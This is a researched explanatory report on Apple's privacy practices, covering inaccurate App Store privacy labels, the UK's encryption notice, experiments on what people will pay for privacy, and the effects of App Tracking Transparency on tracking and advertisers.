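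A much larger study, *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023), compared developers' privacy labels with their privacy policies. It used language models to read the policies of 474,669 apps and work out what label each policy implied. Among apps labeled as collecting no data, 97% had policies indicating that they did. This does not prove that the labels were false. The researchers acknowledge that neither a policy nor a label proves what an app does, and the software that reads the policies makes mistakes. About 65% of the apps seemed to use template policies, which may describe data collection that the app never carries out.

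Ali and colleagues also cite a study by Kollnig (2022) that examined the code and traffic of 1,759 apps. Of those that claimed to collect no data, 80% contained at least one tracking library, a piece of ready-made code from a tracking company. A developer who collects nothing has no obvious reason to include such code, though its presence does not prove that it sent anything.

The problem was still present in September 2026, when *AVP-Inspect* (2026) reported 1,785 privacy label violations in apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In 658 of them, across 64 apps, the app sent data that its developer had expressly denied collecting on the label.

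Many of the false labels are probably honest mistakes. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, and they must declare whatever data that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the labelling guides that 18 popular suppliers of such code gave developers, and found 14 of them wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier, Flurry, received precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location data. A developer who followed it would have published a false label in good faith. Other cases look worse. The researchers found 347 developers who said they needed data to make the app function when it was used for advertising.

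Apple could do more to keep privacy labels accurate. Ali and colleagues suggest automatically checking an app's privacy policy when a developer submits the app, which would at least catch labels that contradict the policy.

### When does honesty pay?

Many companies keep promises that customers cannot easily check, and economists usually explain this by reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) argued that a company will keep its word, even if no court can enforce it, when it would lose more in future sales than it would gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler assumed that cheated customers find out and tell everyone else. That assumption is often false for privacy, so a useful version of the model has to include the chance that nobody notices.

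Suppose a company earns a profit of m in each period, say a year, while customers trust it. By secretly misusing their data, it can earn g more per period. In each period, customers discover the cheating with probability d. If they do, they leave, and the company earns nothing after that. The company prefers money now to money later, so it values a pound next period at δ pounds today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

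If the company is always honest, its profits are worth

m + δm + δ²m + … = m/(1−δ).

If it cheats, it earns m + g in the current period. With probability 1−d nobody notices, and it starts the next period in the same position as before. The value of cheating, C, is therefore

C = m + g + δ(1−d)C, which gives C = (m + g)/(1−δ+δd).

Honesty pays if m/(1−δ) is at least as large as C. Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives

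m(1−δ) + mδd ≥ m(1−δ) + g(1−δ).

The terms in m(1−δ) cancel, leaving

**g ≤ mδd/(1−δ).**

The right-hand side is the present value of the company's future profits, δm/(1−δ), multiplied by the chance that cheating this period will destroy them.

An invented company with m = 10 and δ = 0.9 has future profits worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. If customers have an even chance of catching it in each period (d = 0.5), honesty pays as long as g is no more than 45, over four times its honest profit. If the chance is one in a hundred (d = 0.01), the limit is only 0.9. A company that could gain 1 extra per period would then do slightly better by cheating, which would be worth about 100.9, compared with 100 for honesty.

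Even these limits are generous, because companies rarely lose all their profit when customers catch them. If exposure cost the company only a fifth of its profit, the limits would be a fifth as high, at 9 and 0.18.

Developers who fill in privacy labels are near the bad end of this range. Apple does not check the labels, users cannot see what data the apps send, and academics have run and tested only a few thousand of more than a million apps. Some evidence also suggests that labels listing sensitive data put buyers off, which gives developers more reason to leave that data out.

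End-to-end encryption cuts g, the gain from cheating, almost to nothing, because a company cannot profit from photographs it cannot see. Its honesty then depends little on reputation. Private Cloud Compute also makes data harder to exploit, but its published software mainly raises d, the chance of detection. Even a small increase can be enough. If the invented company could gain 5 per period by cheating, honesty would be more profitable once d reached about 0.056, or one chance in 18. Outside researchers can therefore keep a company honest even if they miss most violations, provided that it has a lot to lose.

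Klein and Leffler also concluded that customers who pay a price premium give a company a reason to be honest, because it loses the premium if they leave. A company that earns no more than it could in another business loses little when its customers leave, so it has little reason to be honest. Advertising has the same effect as a premium, since the company cannot recover the money it spent once people stop trusting the name.

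In the model, the company is free to choose, but in practice a government sometimes orders it to break a promise it would rather keep.

### Britain's demand for iCloud data

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a "technical capability notice". As Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), the notice requires the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company must not reveal the notice's existence without the home secretary's permission.

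In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served such a notice on Apple, requiring it to be able to provide data protected by Advanced Data Protection anywhere in the world. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK. The ten categories it covers, including photos and backups, reverted to keys Apple holds. The other 15 categories kept their end-to-end encryption, as did iMessage messages and FaceTime calls. Apple said it had never built "a backdoor or master key" to any of its products and never would.

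Apple could not switch the feature off itself for British customers who already used it, because their devices had to upload the keys first. Apple said it would give these customers a period to turn the feature off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts.

The dispute then became hard to follow, partly because the government would not admit that the notice existed. Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, according to the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On 1 October, the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September.

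The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of an unspecified "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Keenan and Basri infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially changed it, under American pressure.

On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri write that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed the existence of a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and the tribunal will hear crucial parts of it in private.

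After the ruling, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a statement to Martin (2026) for *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The spokesperson said that judges can already authorise searches of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep its ability to help the police. The comparison is incomplete because Apple can keep access to suspects' backups only by keeping access to other customers' backups too, whereas the police can search one house without weakening the locks on every other house.

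It is unclear how far Apple has satisfied the government. Martin thinks Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature. But if the original notice covered accounts worldwide, as the Washington Post reported, withdrawing the feature in one country would not have satisfied it.

Because of the encryption, the government could not obtain the protected data by ordering Apple to look it up. It had to seek a change to the product, and customers could see that change. If Apple had held the keys from the start, it could have handed over data under a warrant without any visible change to iCloud. It can now do that for new British users' data in the ten categories.

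However, a company that offers encryption can later withdraw it. iCloud's protections depend on the state in China as well as in Britain, since Apple stores Chinese customers' iCloud data in China. Britain's secrecy rule is a bigger worry for customers, because a company less willing to fight could have built the access the British government wanted and stayed silent, as the law required. Public inspection helps because, if a government ordered Apple to weaken Private Cloud Compute, the altered software would have to appear in the public log before any phone would send it data, unless Apple also altered the phones.

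As of late November 2026, Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable to anyone in the UK who had not turned it on before Apple withdrew it. A new customer in London therefore cannot keep the only keys to their iPhone's backups, while a customer in New York with the same iPhone can.

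## Do buyers pay more for privacy?

A believable privacy promise can still earn a company nothing if its customers don't much want privacy. Discussions of customer demand for privacy tend to merge three claims: that people say they value it, that they will give up money or convenience for it, and that it has raised Apple's sales or prices. There is less evidence for each claim than for the one before it. Someone who tells a pollster that tracking is wrong may still buy the cheaper phone, and someone who pays a little extra at an online shop that protects customer data may still choose a phone for its camera.

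### What people say

In surveys, people regularly say that they worry about their data and that they act on this worry. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2005 survey in which 64% of respondents said they had decided against buying something because they were concerned about how the company would use their personal information.

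When researchers ask people how much they would pay for privacy, they tend to name modest sums. *Smartphone users value their privacy and are willing to pay for it* (Savage, 2013) described a survey of 1,726 people in seven American cities, in which the representative respondent would pay an extra $2.28 for an app that concealed their browsing history and $4.05 for one that concealed their contacts. In a survey Ellen Rose published in 2005, most people said they were highly sensitive about privacy, but only 47.5% would pay anything for enforceable property rights in their own data.

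A respondent who names $4.05 does not have to pay it, and may want to sound careful about privacy. Tan, Sharif and colleagues note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* that earlier researchers had found it difficult to get real valuations from hypothetical questions.

### Shoppers who could see privacy ratings

Tsai and colleagues therefore had people shop with real money. Their experiment used Privacy Finder, a search engine that rated online shops with up to four green boxes, depending on how well their privacy policies matched the user's preferences. Participants came to a laboratory in Pittsburgh and used their own credit cards to buy two items, one ordinary and one that many people would rather keep private. The items were batteries and sex toys, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from the journal's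 publisher. The researchers covered the cost and let participants keep the change, so anyone who chose a more expensive shop kept less money. In an earlier experiment with the same search engine, the researchers had just reimbursed participants, so they had no reason to care about price.

One group saw search results with the privacy ratings, and another saw plain results. A third saw similar icons that conveyed irrelevant information, to test whether people simply preferred shops with green boxes next to them.

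People who saw the privacy ratings tended to buy from the better-rated shops, and some paid more to do so, for both kinds of product, while people who did not see the ratings tended to buy at the lowest price. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) calls the premiums "moderate". It adds that a European field study also found people paying extra when privacy information was prominent, and that another study found people unwilling to pay for privacy when it was not.

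This is probably the best experimental evidence that some people will pay more for privacy, but it overstates the general public's willingness to pay, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who were already concerned about privacy. The ratings were also based on the shops' own policies, and nobody had checked whether the shops followed them.

A survey the researchers ran beforehand is less encouraging for Apple. In 2006, they asked 276 online shoppers how likely various privacy problems were and how much trouble each would cause. Respondents were least troubled by the problems they thought most likely, including shops tracking which items they clicked on and inferring their interests. These are close to the practices Apple attacks in its advertisements, though opinion may have changed since the survey.

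### The gift-card experiment

Acquisti and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people place a stable value on privacy. Over three weekend days, research assistants stood outside two women's clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh and invited shoppers to fill in a survey about spending money. The 349 women who took part each received a Visa gift card as a reward, and the survey was a pretext for a test involving these cards. The researchers promised not to link the shopper's name to purchases made with a $10 card, but said they would do so with a $12 card. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked".

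A shopper who values anonymity at more than $2 should choose the $10 anonymous card over the $12 identified card, whichever card she has at the start. The researchers assigned the women to groups at random, so roughly the same share of each group should have chosen anonymity.

| What the shopper started with | Chose $10 anonymous card | Chose $12 identified card | Share choosing anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
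| The $10 anonymous card | 37 | 34 | 52.1% |
| No card, with the anonymous card described first | 35 | 48 | 42.2% |
| No card, with the identified card described first | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| The $12 identified card | 6 | 56 | 9.7% |

Women who started with anonymity were more than five times as likely to end up with it as women who would have had to pay $2 for it. Laziness is unlikely to explain this, because swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and taking another from a bin within arm's reach. Confusion is also unlikely, because when a fifth group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, 95.7% took the card that was better in both respects. The order in which the assistants described the cards may also have mattered, but its apparent effect was small enough that it could be due to chance.

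The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If losses count double, a woman who holds the anonymous card will swap it for an extra $2 only if she values anonymity at less than $1, because losing it feels twice as bad. A woman who holds the identified card will give up $2 for anonymity only if she values it at more than $4, because losing $2 feels like losing $4. Anyone whose value lies between $1 and $4 keeps the card she started with. The gap between the top and bottom rows of the table suggests that about 42% of the shoppers would have kept whichever card they started with, regardless of the exact weight they gave to losses.

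Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give something up, and willingness to pay is the most they would spend to get it. Acquisti and colleagues roughly estimated both by assuming that women who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and that the rest valued it at nothing. By this estimate, anonymity was worth an average of $1.04 to women who already had it and $0.19 to women who did not. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 in studies of ordinary private goods.

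The experiment was small, its participants were all women at one mall, and the choice was about hiding purchases from researchers rather than advertisers. Even so, it gives strong reason to doubt any single figure for what privacy is worth. A survey of what people would pay for a more private app doesn't measure what they would demand to give up privacy they already had, which might be several times as much.

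### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. In the best-known demonstration, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave up their friends' contact details for free pizza. The experiment was part of a project that offered a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency, to thousands of students. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker first circulated the study in 2017 with the subtitle "Small Money, Small Costs, Small Talk", which is a fair summary of the results:

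- **Small money.** An incentive as minor as pizza sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.
- **Small costs.** The researchers listed the available wallets in random order. The order affected which one students adopted, and the choice often clashed with the privacy preferences they had stated.
- **Small talk.** Reassuring but irrelevant information made students readier to give up private data.

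The pizza result is a limited measure of what people will pay for their own privacy, since the details belonged to somebody else. The finding about reassurance matters more for Apple. If irrelevant reassurance can change people's behaviour, a company can benefit from presenting its products as private whether or not they are.

ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute, cites a study that surveyed users of Alipay, the Chinese payment app, and found no relationship between how much they said they cared about privacy and how often they let other services use their data. Users who worried more also had a higher demand for digital services. ITIF uses the study to argue against stricter data rules, but people who use many digital services may worry more because they have more data at risk.

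One interpretation of the paradox is that people's actions are better evidence of what they want than their words, and that they give away their data because they do not care much about it. The main objection is that people cannot act on a preference if they do not know what they are choosing. A user who taps "accept" may have no idea who will receive the data or what harm could follow years later. Data sharing also usually comes as part of a larger deal. A shopper who uses a pharmacy's loyalty card wants the discount, so her choice reveals little about how much she values her purchase records on their own.

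The Pittsburgh shopping experiment supports this objection, because people behaved differently once they could see the ratings. But poor information cannot be the whole explanation. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the MIT study, reports that more information about the trade-offs did not make students any less likely to act against their stated preferences. An experiment in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) also showed that neither ignorance nor indifference fully explains people's choices.

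The two findings about information may be compatible. Privacy Finder put a simple rating next to each price at the moment of choice, when a better-rated shop was one click away, whereas general information about trade-offs leaves people to work out what to do. The gift card experiment also showed that people can care about privacy and understand the choice, yet still decide according to which card they were given first.

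### What happened when apps had to show labels

Apple began to require privacy labels in the App Store in December 2020, creating something like a huge version of the shopping experiment. The labels are often wrong, but customers could still react to them.

Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, studied 7,692 popular apps in the United States with both iPhone and Android versions, from January 2020 to August 2021. Android had no privacy labels at the time, so each app's Android version served as a comparison. Suppose an app's weekly iPhone downloads fell from 1,000 to 900 after its label appeared, while its Android downloads rose from 1,000 to 1,050. Without the label, iPhone downloads would presumably also have risen to 1,050, so the label seems to have cut them by about 14%.

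After the labels appeared, the study found that iPhone downloads fell by an average of 14% and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases by 15%, relative to Android. The pattern fits a concern for privacy. Apps that did not collect data for tracking had no significant fall in downloads. The most popular apps lost less than others, presumably because they are harder to replace. Across 90 countries, the reaction was stronger where people expressed more worry about companies' use of their data, so survey answers do seem to have some connection with behavior.

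In *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, a comment on the study, Jin (2023) questioned whether the labels caused all of this. Apple began enforcing App Tracking Transparency in April 2021, in the middle of the period, and only on its own devices, so comparing iPhones with Android cannot remove its effect. The rule made it harder for advertisers to tell which ads had led to a download. If developers advertised less on iPhones as a result, downloads would have fallen even if no customer cared about privacy. Developers could also choose when to publish a label, since they needed one only when they updated the app. Jin also asked why developers rarely changed their labels if customers were reacting so strongly. No more than 2.6% of apps revised theirs in any quarter.

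App Tracking Transparency cannot explain the start of the decline. Many developers published their labels in December 2020 or soon afterwards, and downloads began to fall in the first week, months before the policy took effect in April 2021. But the decline kept growing, and the 14% is an average over all the weeks after the labels appeared, including those after the policy took effect. The labels' own effect could therefore be much smaller. Bian and colleagues reported the same two figures at a conference in June 2024.

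*Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022) found a much smaller effect. It followed the top 100 apps in each App Store category and used an app's rank as a measure of demand. Among free apps, each broad type of data collection listed on the label was associated with a fall in rank of about 0.5%, or a quarter of one place for an app ranked 50th. It found no statistically significant effect for paid apps.

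Part of the difference comes from the method. If labels reduced downloads of every app by 14%, no app's rank would change, so ranks can miss a general decline. Customers are also least willing to replace leading apps. But Garg and Telang had no Android comparison, and neither study establishes the size of the effect. The safest conclusion is that labels discouraged some people from downloading some apps that collect a lot of data, especially when a similar app was available.

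People give up very little when they skip a free game because of its privacy label, so this doesn't show that they would pay more for a private phone.

### Has privacy sold more iPhones?

iPhone owners and Android owners differ in too many ways for a simple comparison of prices or sales to reveal the value of privacy. People may choose an iPhone for its design, its camera or the status it confers. They may stay because their apps, photographs and accessories would be troublesome to replace. Every iPhone also comes with Apple's privacy protections, so there is no cheaper, less private iPhone whose price could serve as a comparison.

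Bian and colleagues mention two facts that are weak evidence against privacy playing a large role in phone purchases. The market shares of iPhones and Android phones stayed stable while Apple was introducing its privacy labels and App Tracking Transparency, though people replace their phones infrequently, so market shares could be slow to change. A 2021 survey of 494 Americans, which they cite, also found no significant difference in privacy attitudes between iPhone and Android owners. If privacy were one of the main reasons to buy an iPhone, one would expect iPhone owners to care about it more, but a survey of that size could miss a modest difference.

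*iPhone and Android switchers swayed by privacy, learning, and AI attitudes*, by the market-research firm MetaFacts, links these attitudes to switching, using a 2024 survey of 12,032 adults in the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan. A survey like this can show that people who switch have different views about privacy from people who stay, but not that those views made them switch. Richer people, for example, might both worry more about privacy and find it easier to afford an iPhone.

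A conjoint study, in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in several features at once, could separate the reasons better. Researchers work out from the choices how much each feature is worth. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues used this method to estimate that a website's protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of personal data was worth between $30.49 and $44.62 to Americans. Acquisti and colleagues objected that the method does not distinguish what people would pay to gain protection from what they would accept to lose it. If buyers already associate Apple with privacy, a conjoint study of phones will also attribute some of the value they place on privacy to the Apple brand.

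Hypothetical choices have the same weakness as other surveys, but researchers can attach real consequences to them. In *Investigating Users' Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, Ul Haque and Khan (2025) used a lottery designed to give participants a reason to answer honestly about paying for privacy controls on internet-connected devices.

Researchers have isolated the value people place on at least one other feature of the iPhone. Apple's messaging app shows messages between iPhones in blue bubbles and messages to Android phones in green ones. *Non-User Externalities and Market Power* reports surveys of American college students in which green bubbles carried a wide stigma, and most iPhone users and most Android users would have preferred Apple to remove them. The researchers then offered iPhone owners money to have their own messages appear green for a time, and the owners demanded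 a substantial amount. *Non User Utility and Market Power*, another version of the paper, explains that this payment reflected their dislike of the green bubbles, because the phones otherwise worked as before.

Researchers could run a privacy version of this experiment by paying iPhone owners to let every app track them for a month, or to turn off Safari's protection against trackers. The result would be informative, but it would measure how much money current owners would require to give up a feature. If phones are like gift cards, Android owners would pay much less to gain it. The experiment would also miss whatever Apple earns from customers who have never opened the privacy settings but generally trust the company.

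A researcher could compare iPhone sales in Britain with sales elsewhere, before and after Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. This might serve as a natural experiment, but steady sales would show only that few buyers cared about one optional setting.

None of the studies above separates privacy's effect on iPhone sales from that of design, status, switching costs and the rest of the brand. The experiments suggest that privacy probably persuades some buyers, but they don't show how many, or how much extra those buyers paid.

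### Keeping customers without charging more

Privacy could be profitable for Apple even if it didn't let Apple charge more, because customers who trust the company may stay longer. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from each customer and loses 10% of its customers each year. The average customer stays for 10 years and brings in $1,000, ignoring interest. If better privacy reduces the annual loss to 9%, the average customer stays for about 11 years and brings in about $1,111, which is 11% more without a price increase. A survey of what buyers will pay would not measure that gain.

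The gift-card experiment gives some reason to expect this pattern. An iPhone owner considering an Android phone resembles a shopper with the anonymous card, because switching would mean giving up privacy she already has. An Android owner considering an iPhone resembles a shopper with the identified card, who would have to pay to gain privacy. Privacy should therefore help Apple more in keeping its own customers than in attracting Google's. This is speculative, since a phone costs a hundred times as much as a gift card and people choose phones for many reasons, but it would explain how privacy could matter commercially without producing a visible price premium.

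Apple seems to be good at keeping customers. Gadget Hacks reported that Apple's net switching rate, which compares the customers a brand gains from rivals with those it loses to them, reached a five-year high of 11% in a survey by AlphaWise, while Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei all had negative rates. But a high rate could reflect the difficulty of moving to another system, or a wish to avoid the green bubbles iPhones use for texts to Android phones, as easily as a preference for privacy.

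If customers become less willing to leave, Apple can also raise prices with less risk of losing them. A price premium might then appear years after the privacy features that helped create it, when it would be even harder to trace to them.

Privacy may also protect Apple's reputation, because a company that stores less data in readable form has less to lose in a breach. A study by Pat Akey and co-authors, cited by Bian and colleagues, found that data breaches lowered companies' share prices and damaged their reputations. The iCloud thefts of 2014 exposed Apple to this risk. The benefit of avoiding a scandal doesn't appear in sales figures, because nobody can count the customers who would have left. But because Apple advertises privacy so heavily, a serious scandal would probably also hurt it more than its rivals.

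## How does App Tracking Transparency work, and what did it cost other companies?

It is hard to tell how much privacy has helped Apple's sales, but easier to measure how one of its privacy rules, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), affected other companies. Apple announced the rule in June 2020, postponed it after developers and advertisers objected, and began enforcing it on 26 April 2021. Because the rule started on a known date and applied only to Apple's devices, economists can compare iPhone apps with Android apps, and businesses that relied heavily on tracking with those that did not.

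### One advertisement, before and after

Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for running shoes on Instagram, which Meta owns. She taps it, the shop's app opens, and she buys a pair. Before ATT, the companies involved could connect these events as follows:

1. Instagram read the phone's advertising identifier (IDFA), a code that Apple had given every device since 2012. Meta recorded that the phone with this code had displayed the advertisement and that its owner had tapped it.
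2. The shop's app contained a piece of Meta's software. When the woman paid, the software sent Meta the details of the purchase and the same code.
3. Meta matched the two records and told the shop that the advertisement had produced a sale.
4. Meta used the sale to decide who should see the advertisement next.

*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) explains the process with a similar example about a Nike shoe. The last step is the most valuable to many advertisers. A small shop often does not know who its likely customers are, so Meta shows the advertisement to a broad audience, observes who buys, and trains a model to find more people like them. Without data on purchases, Meta can see only who tapped on the advertisement, and many people who tap never buy anything.

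Since April 2021, apps have had to show Apple's prompt asking for permission before tracking a user's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track", and the developer can add a sentence explaining the request. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the other conditions. An app can show the prompt only once. Developers may not reward people who agree or withhold features from people who refuse. Users can also block the prompt for all apps in the phone's settings.

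An app that asks for the advertising identifier receives a string of zeros unless the user agrees to tracking. In the example, Meta still knows that the woman tapped the advertisement, and the shop still knows that she bought the shoes, but they no longer share a code that connects the two events. ATT reduces what companies know about her when they choose which advertisements to show, but it does not limit how many she sees.

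The shop and Meta might both have her email address, which they could use in place of the missing code. Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use* also requires developers to get permission for this, even if the email address or phone number is "hashed", meaning scrambled in a way that always gives the same result for the same person. Apple enforces its ban on using the identifier through software that replaces it with zeros, but companies match email addresses on their own servers, where Apple cannot see what they do.

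Apple's SKAdNetwork, launched in 2018, gives advertisers another way to measure results. It confirms that an advertisement led somebody to install an app, but does not reveal who. The developer can group new users by what they do, such as whether they spent nothing, a little or a lot. As *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) explains, Apple then reports how many users from each campaign fall into each group. The reports arrive after a delay, and Apple withholds detail when a group is so small that somebody could identify its members.

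A shop might therefore learn that a campaign brought in 200 new users and that ten of them spent a lot, but not which ten, so it could not ask Meta to find similar people. SKAdNetwork also began as a way to count installations, so it would have missed the woman's purchase if she already had the shop's app. Apple released a successor, AdAttributionKit, in March 2024 and later extended it to people who return to an app they already have.

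### How many people agree?

Published consent rates vary from about 11% to 80%, largely because they measure different things. Rijo reports early rates of 11% to 15%. The measurement company AppsFlyer reported about 40% in 2021 and 50% in 2025, according to Moburst's *IDFA in 2026*.

Suppose an iPhone app has 1,000 users, of whom 300 have turned off all tracking requests and 200 have not yet seen the prompt. Of the 500 who have seen it, 200 agreed to tracking. The consent rate is 40% among people who saw the prompt, but 20% among all the app's users. Both figures are correct, and a company can publish whichever suits it.

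A consent rate also leaves out apps that never show the tracking prompt. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) found that only 24.7% of apps in a sample from late 2021 had declared the permission needed to show it. Advertisers cannot obtain the identifier from the rest, even if users would have agreed.

Advertisers therefore care more about the share of all users, or of all ad impressions, for which tracking is possible. Rijo cites an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the trackable share of iPhone users in the United States fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023) found a similar share among 218 million ad impressions in American and European apps in 2023. The user was trackable in 17% of impressions on Apple devices and 91% on Android.

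Opt-in rates may overstate how often a company can follow someone from an ad to a purchase, because that requires permission in both the app that shows the ad and the app where the purchase happens. If 40% of people agree in each app, and the two decisions are unrelated, only 16% agree in both. The real share is probably higher, since someone who allows one app to track them is more likely to allow another.

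AppsFlyer, which publishes opt-in rates, sells advertising measurement and has a commercial interest in showing that such measurement still works. Usercentrics, which sells software for obtaining consent, reports an average opt-in rate of 80% among its own customers. Those customers have paid for help getting people to agree, so the figure is weak evidence about apps in general.

Consent to tracking seems to have risen. eMarketer's *Advertising is still recovering after a year of AppTrackingTransparency* (2022), which summarises AppsFlyer's data, gives a low of 23.64% in the first months and just under 50% a year later. Consent may rise further in the European Union, where competition authorities have pressed Apple to change the prompt. Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026) quotes the German regulator as saying that Apple will remove "possibly discouraging symbols and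 wording". Rijo's *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (2026) adds that apps in the EU will be allowed to ask again a year after a refusal, starting with iOS 27.2.

### What stopped and what continued

Kollnig and colleagues tested whether "Ask App Not to Track" works. They took 1,759 free apps from the British App Store and compared a version of each from before iOS 14 with one that its developer had updated under the new rules. They ran the old versions on an iPhone that allowed tracking and the new versions on one set to refuse it. They left each app running for 30 seconds without interacting with it and recorded what it transmitted. British public research funding and an Oxford University programme paid for the work.

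The ban on the identifier worked completely. Before the change, 26% of the apps sent the identifier over the internet, and afterwards none did.

Most of the machinery for tracking was still in place, however. The average app contained 3.7 tracking libraries before the change and 3.6 after it. When an app started, it contacted an average of 4.0 tracking addresses before and 4.7 after. More apps also transmitted details of the phone:

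| Information sent | Apps before the change | Apps after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| iPhone model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Version of iOS | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Mobile network | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Name the owner gave the phone | 2.5% | 4.2% |

These details matter because they allow fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its characteristics instead of by a code. Millions of people own the same model of iPhone, so the model alone doesn't identify anyone. But if a company sees the same home internet address, iPhone model, iOS version and network in two apps, and only one of the four people in that home has a phone that matches, it can be fairly confident that the same person used both apps.

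Apple's agreement with developers forbids fingerprinting, whether or not the user agrees to tracking. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps doing something very similar. The apps sent information about the phone to servers belonging to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and received a shared identifier in return. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some of the apps still obtained the identifier, and others had begun encrypting their messages, so the researchers could no longer read them. They did not see the same behaviour in a test on iOS 15, but they could examine only about ten apps.

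Nine apps out of about 1,700 is not many, but the method could reveal only the clumsiest cases. The researchers could see the phone's details leaving the device but not what companies did with them. There are innocent reasons to send some of these details, such as telling a developer which model of phone crashed. The figures in the table therefore show how many apps sent information that would help with fingerprinting, not how many users were fingerprinted.

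The study also covered only apps that existed before the rule, and new apps might behave differently. Its main conclusion is still persuasive, that ATT made tracking people much harder for small data brokers than for companies such as Google and Meta. The brokers depended on the identifier, while the large companies have other ways to identify people because hundreds of apps contain their code and billions of people sign in to their services.

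### What it cost the large platforms

Meta, then called Facebook, told investors that its revenue would have grown between the second and third quarters of 2021 if Apple had not changed the rules. Other companies reported smaller effects. Twitter said the effect on its revenue was lower than expected, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, called the effect on YouTube "modest". Google's largest business, search advertising, depends less on tracking, because people who type "running shoes" into a search engine have already shown what they want.

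In early 2022, Meta estimated that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue of about $118 billion. People sometimes confuse this estimate with a 2021 Financial Times calculation that put the combined losses of Snap, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube at nearly $10 billion.

Meta's figure is a forecast by an interested party. Executives benefit from blaming slow growth on another company, but misleading investors is illegal, which gives the statement some weight. Nobody outside Meta can check the figure, because that would require knowing how much advertisers would have spent without ATT. Meta also faced growing competition from TikTok and a weaker advertising market in the same period. The figure is credible only as a rough estimate.

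Investors may have expected more lasting damage. Analysts estimated that the major advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined stock-market value after the rule took effect. This number is much larger because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Market value also changes for many other reasons.

### What it cost advertisers

Meta's lost revenue does not measure the harm to its advertisers, because a shop that spends less on Instagram saves that money but may also lose sales. Two groups of economists have tried to estimate that harm, one with an experiment and the other with sales records.

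Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, ran the experiment inside Meta for one week in the autumn of 2021, across 70,909 real advertising campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. For each campaign, Meta set aside two groups of users, each with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. In the first group, Meta showed the ad to people it expected to buy, using data on purchases from shops' websites and apps. In the second, it showed the ad to people it expected to tap on it, which it can predict using data from its own apps.

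Within each group, Meta withheld the advertisement from a random tenth of users, which let the researchers subtract people who would have bought the product anyway. If 30 in every 1,000 people eligible to see a shoe advertisement buy the shoes, and 20 in every 1,000 of the others do, the advertisement produced ten extra customers per 1,000 eligible people.

The typical campaign spent $38.16 to win each extra customer when it had data on purchases, and $49.93, or 31% more, when it didn't. Roughly nine campaigns in ten did worse without the data, and small advertisers lost much more than large ones.

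Because the assignment was random, the experiment is strong evidence that purchase data is valuable to advertisers, but it doesn't estimate what ATT cost them. ATT removed data about some iPhone users, whereas the experiment stopped using purchases as the target for everyone in the second group. The experiment also changed one campaign at a time. When every advertiser loses data at once, the price of advertising may fall, and platforms have reason to invent new methods. But Meta's prediction software still contained traces of outside data even in the second group, so losing all such data might hurt advertisers more.

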